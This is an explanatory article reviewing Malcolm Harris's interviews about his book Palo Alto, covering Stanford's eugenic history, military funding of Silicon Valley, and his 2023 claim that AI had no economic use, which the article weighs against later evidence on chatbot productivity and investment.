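# Malcolm Harris's interviews on Silicon Valley and AI since 2023

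## Who is Malcolm Harris, and which interviews did he give?

Malcolm Harris (born 1988) is an American journalist, critic and editor who grew up in Palo Alto, California, the town next to Stanford University where much of Silicon Valley began. He studied at the University of Maryland, writes freelance and is an editor at The New Inquiry, a left-wing magazine. In February 2023 he published *Palo Alto: A History of California, Capitalism, and the World*, a 720-page Marxist history of his home town, and he discussed it in podcast, radio and magazine interviews for months afterward. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT the previous November, so some of the interviews touched on artificial intelligence, but far more of the discussion was about railroads, racehorses, eugenics and nuclear missiles.

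*Palo Alto* was Harris's third book. His first, *Kids These Days* (2017), treats American millennials as "human capital", a generation that schools and employers push to work harder and harder for a shrinking reward. His second, *Shit Is Fucked Up and Bullshit* (2020), collects essays he wrote between 2010 and 2019. *Palo Alto* became a national bestseller and a finalist for the Los Angeles Times Book Prize, according to This Is Hell!'s *Silicon Valley Vs. Humanity*. He followed it with *What's Left* (2025), about three political routes through the climate crisis.

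Harris told Adrian Chen, in *Malcolm Harris on Palo Alto, Political Awakenings, and Being Replaced by Robots*, a conversation for Interview magazine, that he first marched at 12 or 13, as a left-wing liberal opposed to the invasion of Afghanistan. The 2008 financial crisis persuaded him that he did not want the economic system to recover, and in 2011 he joined Occupy Wall Street, the protest movement against the power of finance, at its first planning assembly. In 2023 he told Emmanuel Olunkwa, in *Malcolm Harris*, an interview for the magazine November, that he was a communist and had needed to find a way to write "a communist book" that a commercial publisher would pay for.

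In Cleveland Review of Books' *Palo Alto, Disinterred*, Harris calls himself a Marxist and says that his book *Palo Alto* "is not a work of journalism". The interviewer, Ryan Baesemann, had asked about his dealings with the Muwekma Ohlone, the Indigenous people whose ancestral land Stanford occupies. Harris answered that he had not tried to tell their version of the story, and had used Indigenous writers as he used his other sources. As a Marxist historian, he explains events by class conflict and the search for profit, and treats famous people as stand-ins for those forces. In For The Wild's *Malcolm Harris on the Globalization of Forgetfulness*, he argues that without William Shockley, the physicist who brought silicon to Silicon Valley, someone else would have filled the role.

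Harris told Olunkwa that he sold the book in early 2020 as part memoir and part local history, at about 80,000 words. The pandemic then ended most of his plans for archival research, so he read stacks of books in a park instead. The manuscript he delivered was a quarter of a million words long, with almost none of the memoir left. He told Baesemann that he has no training as a historian. When he makes a claim about the nineteenth century in an interview, he is usually repeating what other scholars found, organized according to his own theory.

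### The Palo Alto system

Harris bases much of what he says about technology companies on a comparison with a horse farm. In Democracy Now!'s *A History of California, Capitalism, and the World*, host Amy Goodman asked him to explain the "Palo Alto system", which she called "this term that you coined". He corrected her, saying that the phrase dates from the 1870s and came from Leland Stanford and his head horse trainer, Charles Marvin.

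Stanford was a railroad magnate and a former governor of California. Harris says that he left San Francisco because angry workers kept gathering outside his mansion, and that he set up a farm for trotting horses on land he bought to the south. At the time, horses pulled farm machinery, streetcars and military equipment. Stanford told the public that his methods could add $100 to the value of each of the country's 13 million horses, a gain of $1.3 billion. Harris recounts this in WNYC Studios' *Silicon Valley’s History of Fumbles with Capitalism*, an episode of the radio show Notes from America, and compares Stanford's claim to a technology company's pitch to investors.

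In Literary Hub's *Malcolm Harris on Palo Alto, the “Town That Efficiency Built”*, Harris explains that semen was the easiest thing for such a farm to sell, but it took years to learn which stallions sired winners, because both the stallions and their foals had to grow up first. Trainers lengthened the wait by customarily leaving colts alone until they were a couple of years old, since hard running could break a younger horse's legs. Stanford and Marvin dropped this custom. They took up the idea of the kindergarten, then new from Germany, built a smaller racetrack, and ran their colts as fast and as young as possible.

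This gave the farm an early indication of a horse's promise. A very fast colt let the farm market its bloodline years before the older kind of proof was available. The pitch also needed the theory that speed was genetic and training merely brought it out. Harris points out that this theory was convenient for the seller, because semen can be shipped while an expensive training center is hard to reproduce elsewhere. The farm did produce the fastest young horses in the world. But Harris says that early speed did not necessarily match a horse's later value, and that the project never came close to improving every horse in the country.

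The Los Angeles Times (2023) describes a training regime that drove young horses to the brink of collapse and trainers who shot the ones that broke down. Harris told The Stranger that Leslie MacLeod, a racing expert of the time, reviewed the system and was impressed, though MacLeod noted that it would ruin some good horses by accident.

Harris told the Los Angeles Times that he and his siblings found the old talk about colts and early potential "chilling" because it sounded like the way people in Palo Alto talked about the town's children, some of whom had killed themselves. This is his most personal use of the comparison and the least well supported. He says in Mental Hellth's *Surviving Techno-Dystopia* that everyone in town understood school pressure to be the cause of the suicides. He also says that the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention produced a report of some 200 pages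 but could not find the explanation.

In *Slowing Our Roll on Silicon Valley*, Harris tells Ben Tumin (2023) that the Stanfords founded Stanford University in 1885 in the name of their only son, who had died the year before. After her husband's death, Jane Stanford sold the farm's horses and turned the whole site over to the university. On The Politics of Everything, a podcast from The New Republic, Harris says he thinks the farm's method survived in the university, which picked the newest and most important technical fields, trained young men to become prominent in them, and collected the prestige when they did. Its first great success was Herbert Hoover, the future president of the United States and a member of the first class, whom the university's own president acclaimed as the youngest and highest-paid mining engineer in the world. Stanford psychologists also adapted a French intelligence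 test into the Stanford–Binet IQ test, which, if the comparison holds, did for children roughly what the small track did for colts.

In *The Obscene Invention of California Capitalism*, an interview for The Nation, Emma Hager asked Harris for the closest present-day case. He chose start-up finance, where founders are "optimizing for the presentation of potential". His example was Instagram, which sold for a fortune before it was "really even a company".

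Harris explained the investor's reasoning to Literary Hub. Someone who must invest $100 million has no use for a promising bookstore, because it could not absorb the money, but a plan to revolutionize reading for the entire world could, even if the plan is terrible. If that plan is one of 20 bets, it needs only about a one-in-15 chance of doing very well. The arithmetic is sound if the bets are independent, since 20 bets at those odds would produce at least one winner about three times in four. An investor can therefore be wrong about nearly every company and still come out ahead, provided the winner is big enough to cover the losses. Harris complained to Hager about the resulting waste, in which a business that would be useful, even profitable, at a modest size gets no money.

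The horse farm works better as a model of how Silicon Valley raises money than as the origin of the practice. Harris concedes to The New Republic's hosts that no one at Stanford today has heard of the Palo Alto system in connection with horses. He says only that people there recognize its premises when he lists them: scale, speed to market, and disruption. This resemblance could have an ordinary cause, since anyone who finances something slow to mature, such as a stallion or a new drug, would like to sell it on early signs of promise. Land and money did pass from the farm to the university, but it is harder to show that a way of thinking passed with them.

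### The interviews

On February 16, 2023, two days after the book came out, the podcast Tech Won't Save Us released a 78-minute conversation with Harris as episode 155. Paris Marx, a Canadian technology writer, has hosted the show since it began in April 2020. It is left-wing by its own description, takes inspiration from the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, and aims to challenge the technology industry's account of itself. Harris had been a guest before, when he argued that the legend of Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, exaggerates Brand's influence.

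The show notes for *The Untold History of Silicon Valley*, an episode of Tech Won't Save Us, list the long influence of eugenics at Stanford, Silicon Valley's profits from America's twentieth-century wars, and the libertarian story about technology, which, according to the notes, hides "a much darker reality". The notes don't mention AI, and no transcript accompanies them. Anything Harris may have said to Marx about AI, jobs or regulation is therefore only in the recording, so quotations on those subjects credited to this episode need checking against the audio.

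Other programs did publish transcripts. Those from The Politics of Everything, For The Wild, Notes from America and Democracy Now! are the best evidence of how Harris talks unedited, though some contain errors. WNYC's transcript of Notes from America, made in a rush, has "Robert Baron" for "robber baron" in a description of Leland Stanford, and WNYC warns that the audio is the authoritative record. The New Republic's transcript of The Politics of Everything has silicon "ships" instead of "chips" going into nuclear missiles.

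The printed interviews have usually been edited. The Stranger condensed its interview, The Nation and the Cleveland Review of Books cut theirs for length, and Tumin edited his transcript for clarity. Literary Hub printed two passages from a longer podcast, The Maris Review. Mental Hellth, November and Interview ran theirs as questions and answers with no notice of cuts, but may still have made some. All of these probably preserve the substance of Harris's answers, but they are less reliable for the exact wording or for what came just before an answer.

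Several broadcasts have a summary instead of a transcript. Brian Hamilton spoke with him for an hour on the New Books Network (*Interview with Malcolm Harris, author of Palo Alto*, 2023), and Sean Illing did the same on The Gray Area (*The dark history of Silicon Valley*, 2023). This Is Hell!'s summary includes one quotation, in which Harris describes Cold War weapons firms working out of low buildings "that look like dentist's offices". Film Comment's podcast *Silicon Valley Movies* was about cinema. The summary of Novara Media's *Fear and Loathing in Silicon Valley w/ Malcolm Harris* is about the industry's later swing toward Donald Trump.

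Harris gave a smaller round of interviews for *What's Left* in 2025. The climate news outlet Drilled talked with him in March about fossil fuels and class conflict, then released a podcast version and a "significantly" edited version on its website. He appeared on the California radio station KPFA's program UpFront on May 16.

| Date | Outlet | Interviewer | Format and surviving text | Main subjects |
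|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Feb. 14, 2023 | The Stranger | Adam Willems | Print, condensed | Horse farm, layoffs, hype |
| Feb. 14, 2023 | New Books Network | Brian Hamilton | Podcast, 59 min.; summary | Silicon Valley as global history |
| Feb. 14, 2023 | Cleveland Review of Books | Ryan Baesemann | Print, edited | Hoover, sources, return of Stanford's land |
| Feb. 16, 2023 | Tech Won't Save Us, ep. 155 | Paris Marx | Podcast, 78 min.; notes | Eugenics, war profits, libertarian story |
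| Feb. 16, 2023 | The Gray Area | Sean Illing | Podcast, 1 hr.; summary | History of Palo Alto and its companies |
| Feb. 27, 2023 | Democracy Now! | Amy Goodman | Broadcast; rush transcript | Internet and government, layoffs |
| Early 2023 | Interview | Adrian Chen | Print, from a Zoom call | Political background, the book, AI |
| March 15, 2023 | The Nation | Emma Hager | Print, edited | California capitalism, labor, start-ups |
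| Spring 2023 | Notes from America | Kai Wright | Radio; rush transcript | Silicon Valley Bank, horse farm, race |
| May 2023 | November | Emmanuel Olunkwa | Print | Writing the book, China, Apple, AI |
| May 12, 2023 | Skipped History | Ben Tumin | Edited transcript | Settlement, IQ tests, unprofitable start-ups |
| 2023 | The Politics of Everything, ep. 62 | Laura Marsh, Alex Pareene | Podcast; transcript | Horse farm, Hoover, missiles |
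| 2023 | For The Wild, ep. 324 | Ayana Young | Podcast; transcript | Universities, internet, land |
| 2023 | This Is Hell! | Not named | Audio; summary, one quotation | Palo Alto's hidden industry |
| 2023 | Mental Hellth | Not named | Print | Suicides, optimization, control of technology |
| 2023 | The Maris Review, in Literary Hub | Maris Kreizman | Podcast; printed passages | Horse farm, venture capital |
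| March 2025 | Drilled | Not named | Print, condensed; podcast | Climate and class conflict |
| May 16, 2025 | KPFA, UpFront | Not named | Radio; summary | *What's Left* |

AI does not come up in the transcripts of The Politics of Everything, For The Wild and Democracy Now!, or in the interviews in the Cleveland Review of Books and Mental Hellth. Harris mentions it in one answer near the end of his Notes from America interview and in his last answer in The Nation. The longer exchanges about AI are in Interview and in November, where Olunkwa's last questions are about it.

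Most of these interviewers liked the book and shared much of its politics, so they seldom pressed him. Chen was the one who told him he was wrong about AI, even though they were old friends. The two met in 2011, when Chen, then at the gossip site Gawker, reported a rumor that Radiohead would play at Occupy Wall Street. Harris had helped spread the rumor, and he admitted in their interview that he had written the email from the band's supposed manager.

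## How does Harris explain the ideology of Silicon Valley?

In most of his 2023 interviews, Harris argued that Silicon Valley has been right-wing from the start. In his account, the men who ran early Stanford believed that some people were worth more than others, and the engineers who came after them grew rich by building weapons to defend an unequal world. This contradicts the usual story, in which hippies and hobbyists built the personal computer and the internet, and money spoiled things later.

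### Bionomics

Stanford's first president, David Starr Jordan, was a fish scientist and a leading eugenicist who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. He brought teachers from Indiana and set up a subject called bionomics. On The New Republic's podcast, Harris described it as studying organisms in controlled environments, ranking them and looking for ways to improve them. Lewis Terman, one of Jordan's recruits, produced the Stanford–Binet IQ test. Harris called it "a test of human quality" on Democracy Now!

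Harris doesn't always mean the same thing by bionomics. He told Hager that it was "the application of capital to the existential functions of man", together with a duty to cultivate better genes, and that it survives under other names as the valley's underlying ideology. He described it to the Cleveland Review of Books as the assumption that economics applies to biology, and called it "still the faith of Palo Alto". The term covers a biology course, a racial doctrine and a belief that competition is natural, and only the last plausibly describes technology executives in general. Harris has good evidence that Stanford's early leaders were eugenicists, but he relies mostly on resemblance to link their ideas to the present. He conceded to Hager that eugenics was widespread in American universities, including Harvard, though he said that Stanford's administration made it a priority.

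Jane Stanford, the founder's widow, wanted the university to be a center of philosophy and spiritualism with the biggest museum in the world, and according to Harris she was about to fire Jordan. Someone poisoned her in California, and she died of a second poisoning in Hawaii in 1905. Jordan insisted that no one had poisoned her. "Jordan did it. You can't prove it", Harris told the Cleveland Review of Books. He softened the passage in his book after reading *Who Killed Jane Stanford?* by the historian Richard White, who blames Jordan less. The story fits badly with Harris's view that impersonal forces make history, because it makes the university's character depend on whether one man kept his job.

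For Harris, the line of eugenic thinking ends with William Shockley, who shared the Nobel Prize for inventing the transistor and later campaigned for the idea that Black people were genetically less intelligent. Harris told For The Wild that Stanford psychologists had tested Shockley as a child, as "a potential tool of US Empire". Shockley missed the cutoff for Terman's study of gifted children. The episode supports Harris's claim that Stanford was sorting children early, but it also suggests that the sorting worked poorly.

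In Mental Hellth, Harris extended his argument about breeding people to the tools they are given. If everyone has a sword, he said, one very skilled fighter can make only so much difference, but with a bomb that fighter can win the war alone. He therefore called machines that multiply what a talented individual can do "a strategy for the preservation of inequality". His main example was Doug Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose Augmentation Research Center in the Stanford area set out, in Harris's words, to augment "human workers and human soldiers". Harris considered LSD experiments part of the same program, because researchers gave engineers and architects small doses to see whether they would work better. He described Peter Thiel and Elon Musk as its endpoint, saying they seem to be trying to raise themselves above humanity as a whole.

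Some weapons have narrowed the gap between people. A musket let a conscript with a few weeks' drill kill a swordsman who had trained since boyhood. Whether a tool widens the gap depends on who can get it and whether it helps the skilled more than the unskilled, and the example of the bomb settles neither question for computers. Harris also says that inequality was the purpose. That is believable of Shockley, but Engelbart wrote about helping people cope with problems that had become too complex for them.

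### Hoover and the associative model

Harris links bionomics to Herbert Hoover through the idea that if some people are better than others, the best ones should run the country. During the First World War Hoover ran food supplies with the help of friends in the food business, and people called him the "food dictator". As commerce secretary in the 1920s he governed by what historians call the associative model, in which the state brings business leaders together and helps them reach shared goals. Harris called this model "sort of the ultimate cartel" on The New Republic's podcast.

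The clearest case in the interviews is zoning, the rules on what people may build where. Harris told For The Wild that Hoover gathered the real estate industry, which produced a model zoning law and justified it legally under the state's police power. He also told Hager it was "no coincidence" that Leland Stanford and his railroad partners called themselves the Associates. That link is weak, because historians chose the word "associative" decades later.

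Alex Pareene, one of the podcast's hosts, saw an irony in fierce anti-communists living on federal money. Harris replied that they had never wanted the federal government to go away and thought its job was "to facilitate what they're doing". This is one of his better answers, because it explains why an industry full of self-described libertarians could take public money for decades without much embarrassment. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 and federal regulators stepped in, Hager suggested that the relationship was parasitic, but Harris preferred the word "cooperative".

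His modern example is a December 2016 meeting, which Thiel helped organize, between President-elect Donald Trump and the heads of the largest technology companies. Harris called it "Hoover par excellence" and said that the companies then began applying for prime defense contracts for the first time. But the turn toward security work had started by 2013, when Amazon won a cloud computing contract from the CIA under Barack Obama.

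Harris locates this tradition in the Hoover Institution, the conservative research center on Stanford's campus. He says that its founding project was "explicitly to combat Marxism", but Herbert Hoover started it in 1919 as a collection of documents on the First World War. Combating Marxism was certainly part of its purpose by 1959, when Hoover made his well-known statement that it should demonstrate the evils of Marx's doctrines.

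David Packard, co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, connects Hoover's generation to Thiel's. He was a Stanford football player, six feet five inches tall, and the university's administration favored him over his less imposing partner, William Hewlett. He sat on the Hoover Institution's board of overseers, rescued the American Enterprise Institute, another conservative think tank, with his own money, and served as Richard Nixon's deputy secretary of defense during the Vietnam War. Thiel later joined the same board. Packard's career is Harris's best evidence for continuity between the two generations, because Packard was a founder of the electronics industry, a Pentagon official and a patron of right-wing ideas. But two men's membership of one board doesn't show that the whole industry was conservative, and Harris told the podcast that he was "a little surprised" by how divided technology executives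 were in the 2000 election.

Laura Marsh, the other host, asked how important technology was to this story, since holding office and paying for think tanks are old and "low-tech" ways of exercising power. Harris answered that the product of Palo Alto "was the nuclear missile", and that people misunderstand what the region made when they think of the personal computer.

### Missiles, and an objection from Steven Levy

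Harris uses "missile Keynesianism" to describe how Palo Alto prospered during the Cold War as the government bought weapons. The term refers to the British economist John Maynard Keynes, who held that government spending can keep an economy going when private spending falls short. Harris also sees a political purpose in this spending. He told the podcast that as colonies rebelled after 1945, the question of the century became whether all peoples would be equal, and that Palo Alto was a suburb with a large stake in the answer being no. He told Sharp magazine (2023) that the military-industrial complex of those years was "very intentional" about elevating young men it considered talented, which connects the older interest in selection to the new military money.

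Harris says that the first generation of silicon chips went into the Minuteman I nuclear missile, and that people who picture a missile as a metal shell with a warhead forget the electronics and the instruments engineers used to test them. The Minuteman I's guidance computer actually used separate transistors, and the Minuteman II was the first of the missiles to use chips. But Fairchild Semiconductor, the valley's most important early chip company, sold transistors for the Minuteman I, so his point that the military was paying still holds.

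Harris's claim about the internet is weaker. He told the podcast that its early use "was running Iran–Contra", the Reagan administration's secret scheme in the mid-1980s to sell arms to Iran and fund rebels in Nicaragua. But ARPANET, the military-funded network from which the internet grew, had been running since 1969, and researchers used it mostly to share computers, files and email. Dispatches' *Heart of Darkness*, in its account of Harris's book, reports that covert operatives were among the first people to use laptops, but that doesn't show that the network was for covert operations. Harris told For The Wild that ARPANET was originally the backbone of America's nuclear response, while on Democracy Now! he complained that people tell the internet's history as a defensive plan when it was "an offensive tool".

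In WIRED, Steven Levy, a technology journalist whose book *Hackers* (1984) celebrates the early computer enthusiasts, objected to Harris that the engineers who founded Fairchild in 1957 were fleeing Shockley. Eight of them had left his laboratory together, and their company, not his, led to Intel and many others. Harris answered that the engineers made chips for bombs.

This reply works as an account of what funded the valley, since military orders helped carry Fairchild through its first years, whatever the eight thought of their old boss. But it doesn't support the claim that bionomics is the valley's underlying ideology. That claim requires beliefs to have passed from Jordan's Stanford to the people who built the industry, and Shockley is a poor link between them if those people walked out on him. Levy's objection is also limited, because the engineers left over how Shockley managed them,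 and he began his public campaign about race and intelligence only in the 1960s. Their departure is therefore poor evidence of what they thought about eugenics.

### The quarrel over the hippies

The best-known critical account of Silicon Valley's politics is "The Californian Ideology", a 1995 essay by the British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron. According to a review by the Clayman Institute, a research center at Stanford, they found that the ideology combined several ideas that should have been incompatible. These included the hope, taken from the New Left of the 1960s, that electronic networks would bring direct democracy, and a romantic faith in the free market like that of the novelist Ayn Rand. Technological determinism, the belief that technology drives social change, held the two together.

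Harris told The New Republic's podcast that he had been ready to write a version of the story that hippies invented the internet. Admirers of the industry think this was good, while critics say the hippies' individualism led to the free-market economics of the 1980s. Harris came to think that both sides were repeating what was "really just branding", because the main event of the period was the Cold War and most of the people in question were working on it. He said that an engineer who builds nuclear missiles all day may also be a hippie, but "it's the missiles that are important", not the engineer's ideas about himself.

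He also thinks the story confuses the counterculture with the New Left. The counterculture was popular and often had no politics. He told Hager about a history by a teacher at his old high school, who remembered conservative students in the late 1960s complaining that they liked the Rolling Stones too and that it didn't make them radicals. When anti-war protesters invited the novelist Ken Kesey, famous for his LSD parties, to address a crowd, he didn't speak against the war and found the protesters obnoxious. The New Left was small, disciplined and "relatively straitlaced". Harris told the podcast that its militants "tried to blow up every computer in the country" because they saw computers as the weak point of the American war machine.

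Separating the two groups improves on the usual story, but the claim about computers goes too far. Harris's example is the bombing of the Pentagon by Students for a Democratic Society, the main student organization of the New Left, but that organization had fallen apart by 1969, and a splinter group, the Weather Underground, planted the bomb in 1972. Some radicals wanted to use computers rather than destroy them. Lee Felsenstein, a veteran of Berkeley's Free Speech Movement, helped run a public computer network in the 1970s and designed the Osborne 1, an early portable computer. Harris himself told Mental Hellth about Stanford protesters who demanded community control of technology, which is hard to reconcile with simple hostility to it.

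He also doesn't address the rival account in any detail. Bunk's review, *The Palo Alto System*, approves of his decision not to "waste time debunking the counterculture smokescreen", and notes that his book leaves out Stewart Brand and John Perry Barlow, the Grateful Dead lyricist who became a campaigner for internet freedom. Harris told the Cleveland Review of Books that the debate over the Californian Ideology appears in the book only "by indication". Both accounts could be right, since Barbrook and Cameron were trying to explain what people in the industry believed in the 1990s, while Harris explains who had paid for the industry and what it made. Branding itself can also affect who wants to work for a company and how strictly politicians are willing to regulate it.

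### Forces, forgetting and the critics

Harris can dismiss what engineers believed because he sees history as "a question of forces, not men", as he told the Cleveland Review of Books. On this view, even Hoover, who had as good a claim as anyone to have shaped events, would look like a clown in a proper history if he said he had. Harris studies one town for a related reason. He told For The Wild that the structure of a whole system is present in each of its parts, so we could learn something about capitalism by looking closely at almost any place, though he thinks we can learn more from Palo Alto than from most.

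Harris believes that Silicon Valley depends on ignoring the past. He told For The Wild that entrepreneurs make fortunes by forgetting that buses exist and then inventing one "for the first time". The Indigenous people who lived on the same land, by contrast, needed to know it in detail to survive. Harris told Olunkwa that forgetfulness is "one of California's main exports" and that the excitement over AI was the latest example.

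If people in the valley remember nothing of its past, Harris can't explain the survival of Jordan's ideas there as a tradition they knowingly pass on. He could say that capitalism keeps producing the same beliefs because it depends on them, which would suit his method. But then they would have appeared even without Jordan or the horse farm, and Palo Alto would be an example of how capitalism works rather than the source of the beliefs.

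A mostly admiring review in The New Republic makes much the same complaint. Harris writes in his epilogue that there is "just capitalism", an impersonal system acting through people, and the reviewer asks how "the Palo Alto System" fits into that account. Slaveholders were already forcing steady increases in output from enslaved people before the Civil War, and colonial officials used scientific management to profit from the people they ruled. The reviewer concludes that Palo Alto is an imperfect frame for so large a history, but praises the connections Harris draws.

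Dispatches, also favorable, warns that Harris's sweeping account risks copying the "flippant grand narrativizing" of Silicon Valley's own rhetoric. A hostile review excerpted by Book Marks, a review aggregator, calls the story "weirdly teleological", so that every fact fits and exceptions "only prove the rule". Beitler (2023), in *The Children of California Shall Be Our Children*, found the book polemical but thorough. In a passage reprinted by Book Marks, he left professional historians to judge its merits.

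"Teleological" fairly describes how Harris treats party politics. He counts executives' support for Republicans as evidence for his view, and he includes the Democrats' long courtship of the industry in the hippie story. When Marsh suggested that Thiel and Musk were not "a new kind of guy", Harris agreed: "No, not at all." In August 2024 he discussed the valley's swing toward Trump with Novara Media. The outlet's summary describes the swing as perhaps a cultural change and lists Musk's importance to NATO among the topics.

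Margaret O'Mara, a historian of the technology industry at the University of Washington, told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, in 2025 that the valley had "always contained multitudes". But she called it "novel" to see so many technology chief executives on the platform at Trump's inauguration that January, and contrasted them with John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie. Harris's account explains why chief executives would want to be close to a president who can give them contracts, but it is less help in explaining why they were now willing to be seen with him. Marsh had asked Harris in 2023 why the right had so rarely claimed credit for Silicon Valley until recently. Harris replied that George W. Bush had many prominent supporters in the industry in 2000, with their own slogan, "B2K". His answer is evidence that conservatives were there all along, but it doesn't explain why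 they had kept so quiet about it.

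## What did he say about AI and jobs, and how has it held up?

Harris discussed AI mainly in a short exchange near the end of his early 2023 interview with Chen, about three months after ChatGPT's release. He said AI was much like cryptocurrency and had no practical economic use. Chen disagreed and thought employers could use it to make office writing less skilled work. Harris was wrong about AI's usefulness, but some of what he said that spring about investors and labor unions has held up better.

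### The exchange with Chen

Chen had been praising recent critics of Silicon Valley for looking past the gadgets to the economic power behind them. He complained that ChatGPT had undone this progress. People were saying that robots were taking our jobs, he said, when the real problem was that somebody was designing them to do it.

Harris said the AI boom had followed the crypto boom so closely that you could watch people repeating the same lines. Experts on Web3, a plan to rebuild the internet around cryptocurrency, had become experts on AI within two weeks, he said. He doubted that the two technologies differed much in economic value. "I fundamentally just don't think it's real", he said, calling AI "not actually useful for any real practical economic purpose".

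Chen said that somebody could make it useful if they wanted to. When Harris asked what for, Chen said deskilling, which means redesigning work so that it needs less skill and the workers become cheaper and easier to replace. Employers had long done this in manufacturing, and he expected them to do it to "content". His sister, who works in communications for nonprofits, could already imagine AI automating her out of a job.

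It is odd that Chen had to raise this, because deskilling is a Marxist idea, best known from Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Harris made a similar point about Apple when he told Olunkwa that the company's real invention was its way of getting computers built. IBM had large plants staffed by trained employees with benefits, while Apple relied on immigrant women who stuffed circuit boards in suburban kitchens and were paid by the piece. Chatbots might change press office work the way piecework changed computer manufacturing, but Harris did not consider this. He joked that the aim might be "revenge on the wordcels", using internet slang for people whose main talent is for words.

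He then recalled an Isaac Asimov story in which people have used calculators for so long that anyone who can add in their head seems a genius. Some writers he had talked to hoped ChatGPT would make their skills seem just as rare. They thought that companies that used it all day would pay $100 an hour for more the next time they saw a sentence by a skilled writer. Harris made no forecast of his own, but this was his only reply to Chen's worry about jobs.

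The story is almost certainly "The Feeling of Power" (1958), in which a lowly technician works out how to do arithmetic on paper, a rare skill. When generals learn of it, they plan to put people inside missiles, because people are cheaper and more expendable than computers, and the technician kills himself. He is a genius, as Harris remembered, but the army decides what his skill is for, so the story is closer to Chen's argument than to the writers' hopes.

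### Does AI have an economic use?

In Steven Levy's WIRED column *A Native Son of Palo Alto Thinks His Hometown Will Kill Us* (2023), Harris praised Google's automatic transcription app. Speech recognition is a branch of AI, and journalists used to spend hours typing up interviews or pay someone else to do it. Harris and Chen were talking about chatbots, a narrower category, but the app shows that AI software was already saving people work by early 2023.

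Chatbots soon did the same. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release and 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to The Yale Review's *What Was AI?*. A 2023 experiment is better evidence against Harris than popularity, since people could be using a chatbot for fun. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks like the ones they did at work and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. Those with the chatbot took about 40% less time, and graders rated their work about 18% higher. This was the kind of office writing that Chen had in mind. By 2026 companies were also selling agents, which The Yale Review describes as tools that take a task and draft code or fill in a calendar.

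The comparison with crypto fails because people mostly buy cryptocurrency hoping to resell it for more, while ChatGPT subscribers can't resell their subscriptions. Customers who keep paying presumably find ChatGPT useful, and by 2025 they were paying OpenAI billions of dollars a year.

Harris claimed that ChatGPT had no use at all, but when he asked for an example, Chen gave him a plausible one. Harris would have had a reasonable case if he had said only that nobody had yet proved chatbots useful. In February 2023 ChatGPT often made up facts, and few businesses had found a dependable use for it.

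Harris's politics did not require AI to be useless. The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow, another left-wing critic of the industry, shares his contempt for the sales pitch but reaches Chen's conclusion about jobs. In *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI*, Doctorow (2026) argues that the danger comes from salesmen who persuade bosses to replace workers with systems that can't do the work. He cares most about "who the machine does it for and who the machine does it to". On this view, people can lose their jobs to a bad tool as easily as to a good one, because only the boss has to believe in it. He also told Rozenshtein, Klonick and colleagues (2026), in *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, that the investment bubble and the new ways of organizing work matter more than what the technology can do. "Reverse centaur" is his term for a person who works as a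 machine's assistant.

Doctorow's argument is better than Harris's, but it still relies on the claim that the systems don't work. ChatGPT was already helping the professionals in Noy and Zhang's study in 2023, and the tools have improved a great deal since. If they keep improving, many of the bosses will have bought something that does what the salesman promised, and Chen's version of the worry will be the relevant one.

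### From crypto to AI

Harris was more convincing when he talked about money. Shortly before his book came out, he told The Stranger that people had been "realizing the truth" about Silicon Valley for a hundred years, but in every cycle they forgot it and got excited about something new. He invited readers to compare the coverage of crypto with the coverage of AI. Referring to the story of the emperor's new clothes, he said you can point at a naked emperor all you like, but whether he is wearing anything makes no difference if you don't have the political power to overthrow him.

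In March he ended his interview with Hager on the same theme. She asked whether the technology bubble would ever burst, then said she now expected it to reinflate. Harris agreed. He said that for a short time everyone had wanted to stop speculating and invest in making microchips domestically. Then, he said, people noticed a chatbot that "sounds like a real person" and decided that a company with no real business plan was worth $100 billion.

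The timing fits his account. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days later. The $100 billion figure was meant as a joke, but investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024. In *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*, from November 2025, Bateman and Zitron (2025) debated what their podcast introduced as the biggest investment mania in decades.

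OpenAI's heavy losses, which have continued even as its sales have grown, also partly support his view. But heavy losses don't reliably predict whether a technology company will last. In 2023, Harris told Tumin in *The Cursed Roots of Silicon Valley* that Uber and the payments company Stripe had never made any money. Uber reported its first annual operating profit for that year, and Stripe said it was profitable in 2024.

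In the same interview he described the career of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as "a series of catastrophes" that financiers had counted as successes. Altman's first company, a location-sharing app called Loopt, did fail to catch on. But Harris's description leaves out that Altman went on to run Y Combinator, the best-known investor in very young start-ups.

Some later events don't fit the picture of money hopping from one fad to another. Crypto survived the arrival of AI, and bitcoin's price passed $100,000 for the first time in December 2024. Harris had also contrasted the chatbot craze with investment in "actual things", yet Bateman and Zitron's podcast put spending on data centers in the trillions of dollars. These are large buildings full of chips, and some will still be useful if the companies that ordered them go bankrupt.

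Harris partly acknowledged this when he told Hager that someone is always "sitting in the chair when the music stops". His example was Amazon, which sold about $600 million of bonds in Europe just before the dot-com crash of 2000 and survived to buy other companies. The internet was both a bubble and a lasting change in how people shop. Harris tended to treat the fate of AI's investors and the fate of the technology as one question, but if AI follows the same course, he will have been right about the investors and wrong about the technology.

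### Criti-hype and superintelligence

Harris is also suspicious of large claims about other technologies. Discussing surveillance and targeted advertising, he told For The Wild that he liked the word "criti-hype", which the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined in 2021 for criticism that accepts and repeats a company's exaggerated claims about its product's power. Harris thought that giving data to social media companies was "more or less the same" as watching television, and that their ads had not revolutionized capitalism. His example was Facebook, which encouraged publishers to switch to video with figures that he said it had "sort of made up". Facebook admitted in 2016 that it had overstated how long people watched videos on average.

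The word would suit some critics of AI, such as those who accept a company's forecast about the end of work and add only that this would be terrible, but not Chen, whose argument depends only on a tool being good enough to write a nonprofit's newsletter. The Facebook story is a reason to check a company's figures, which sometimes turn out to be true.

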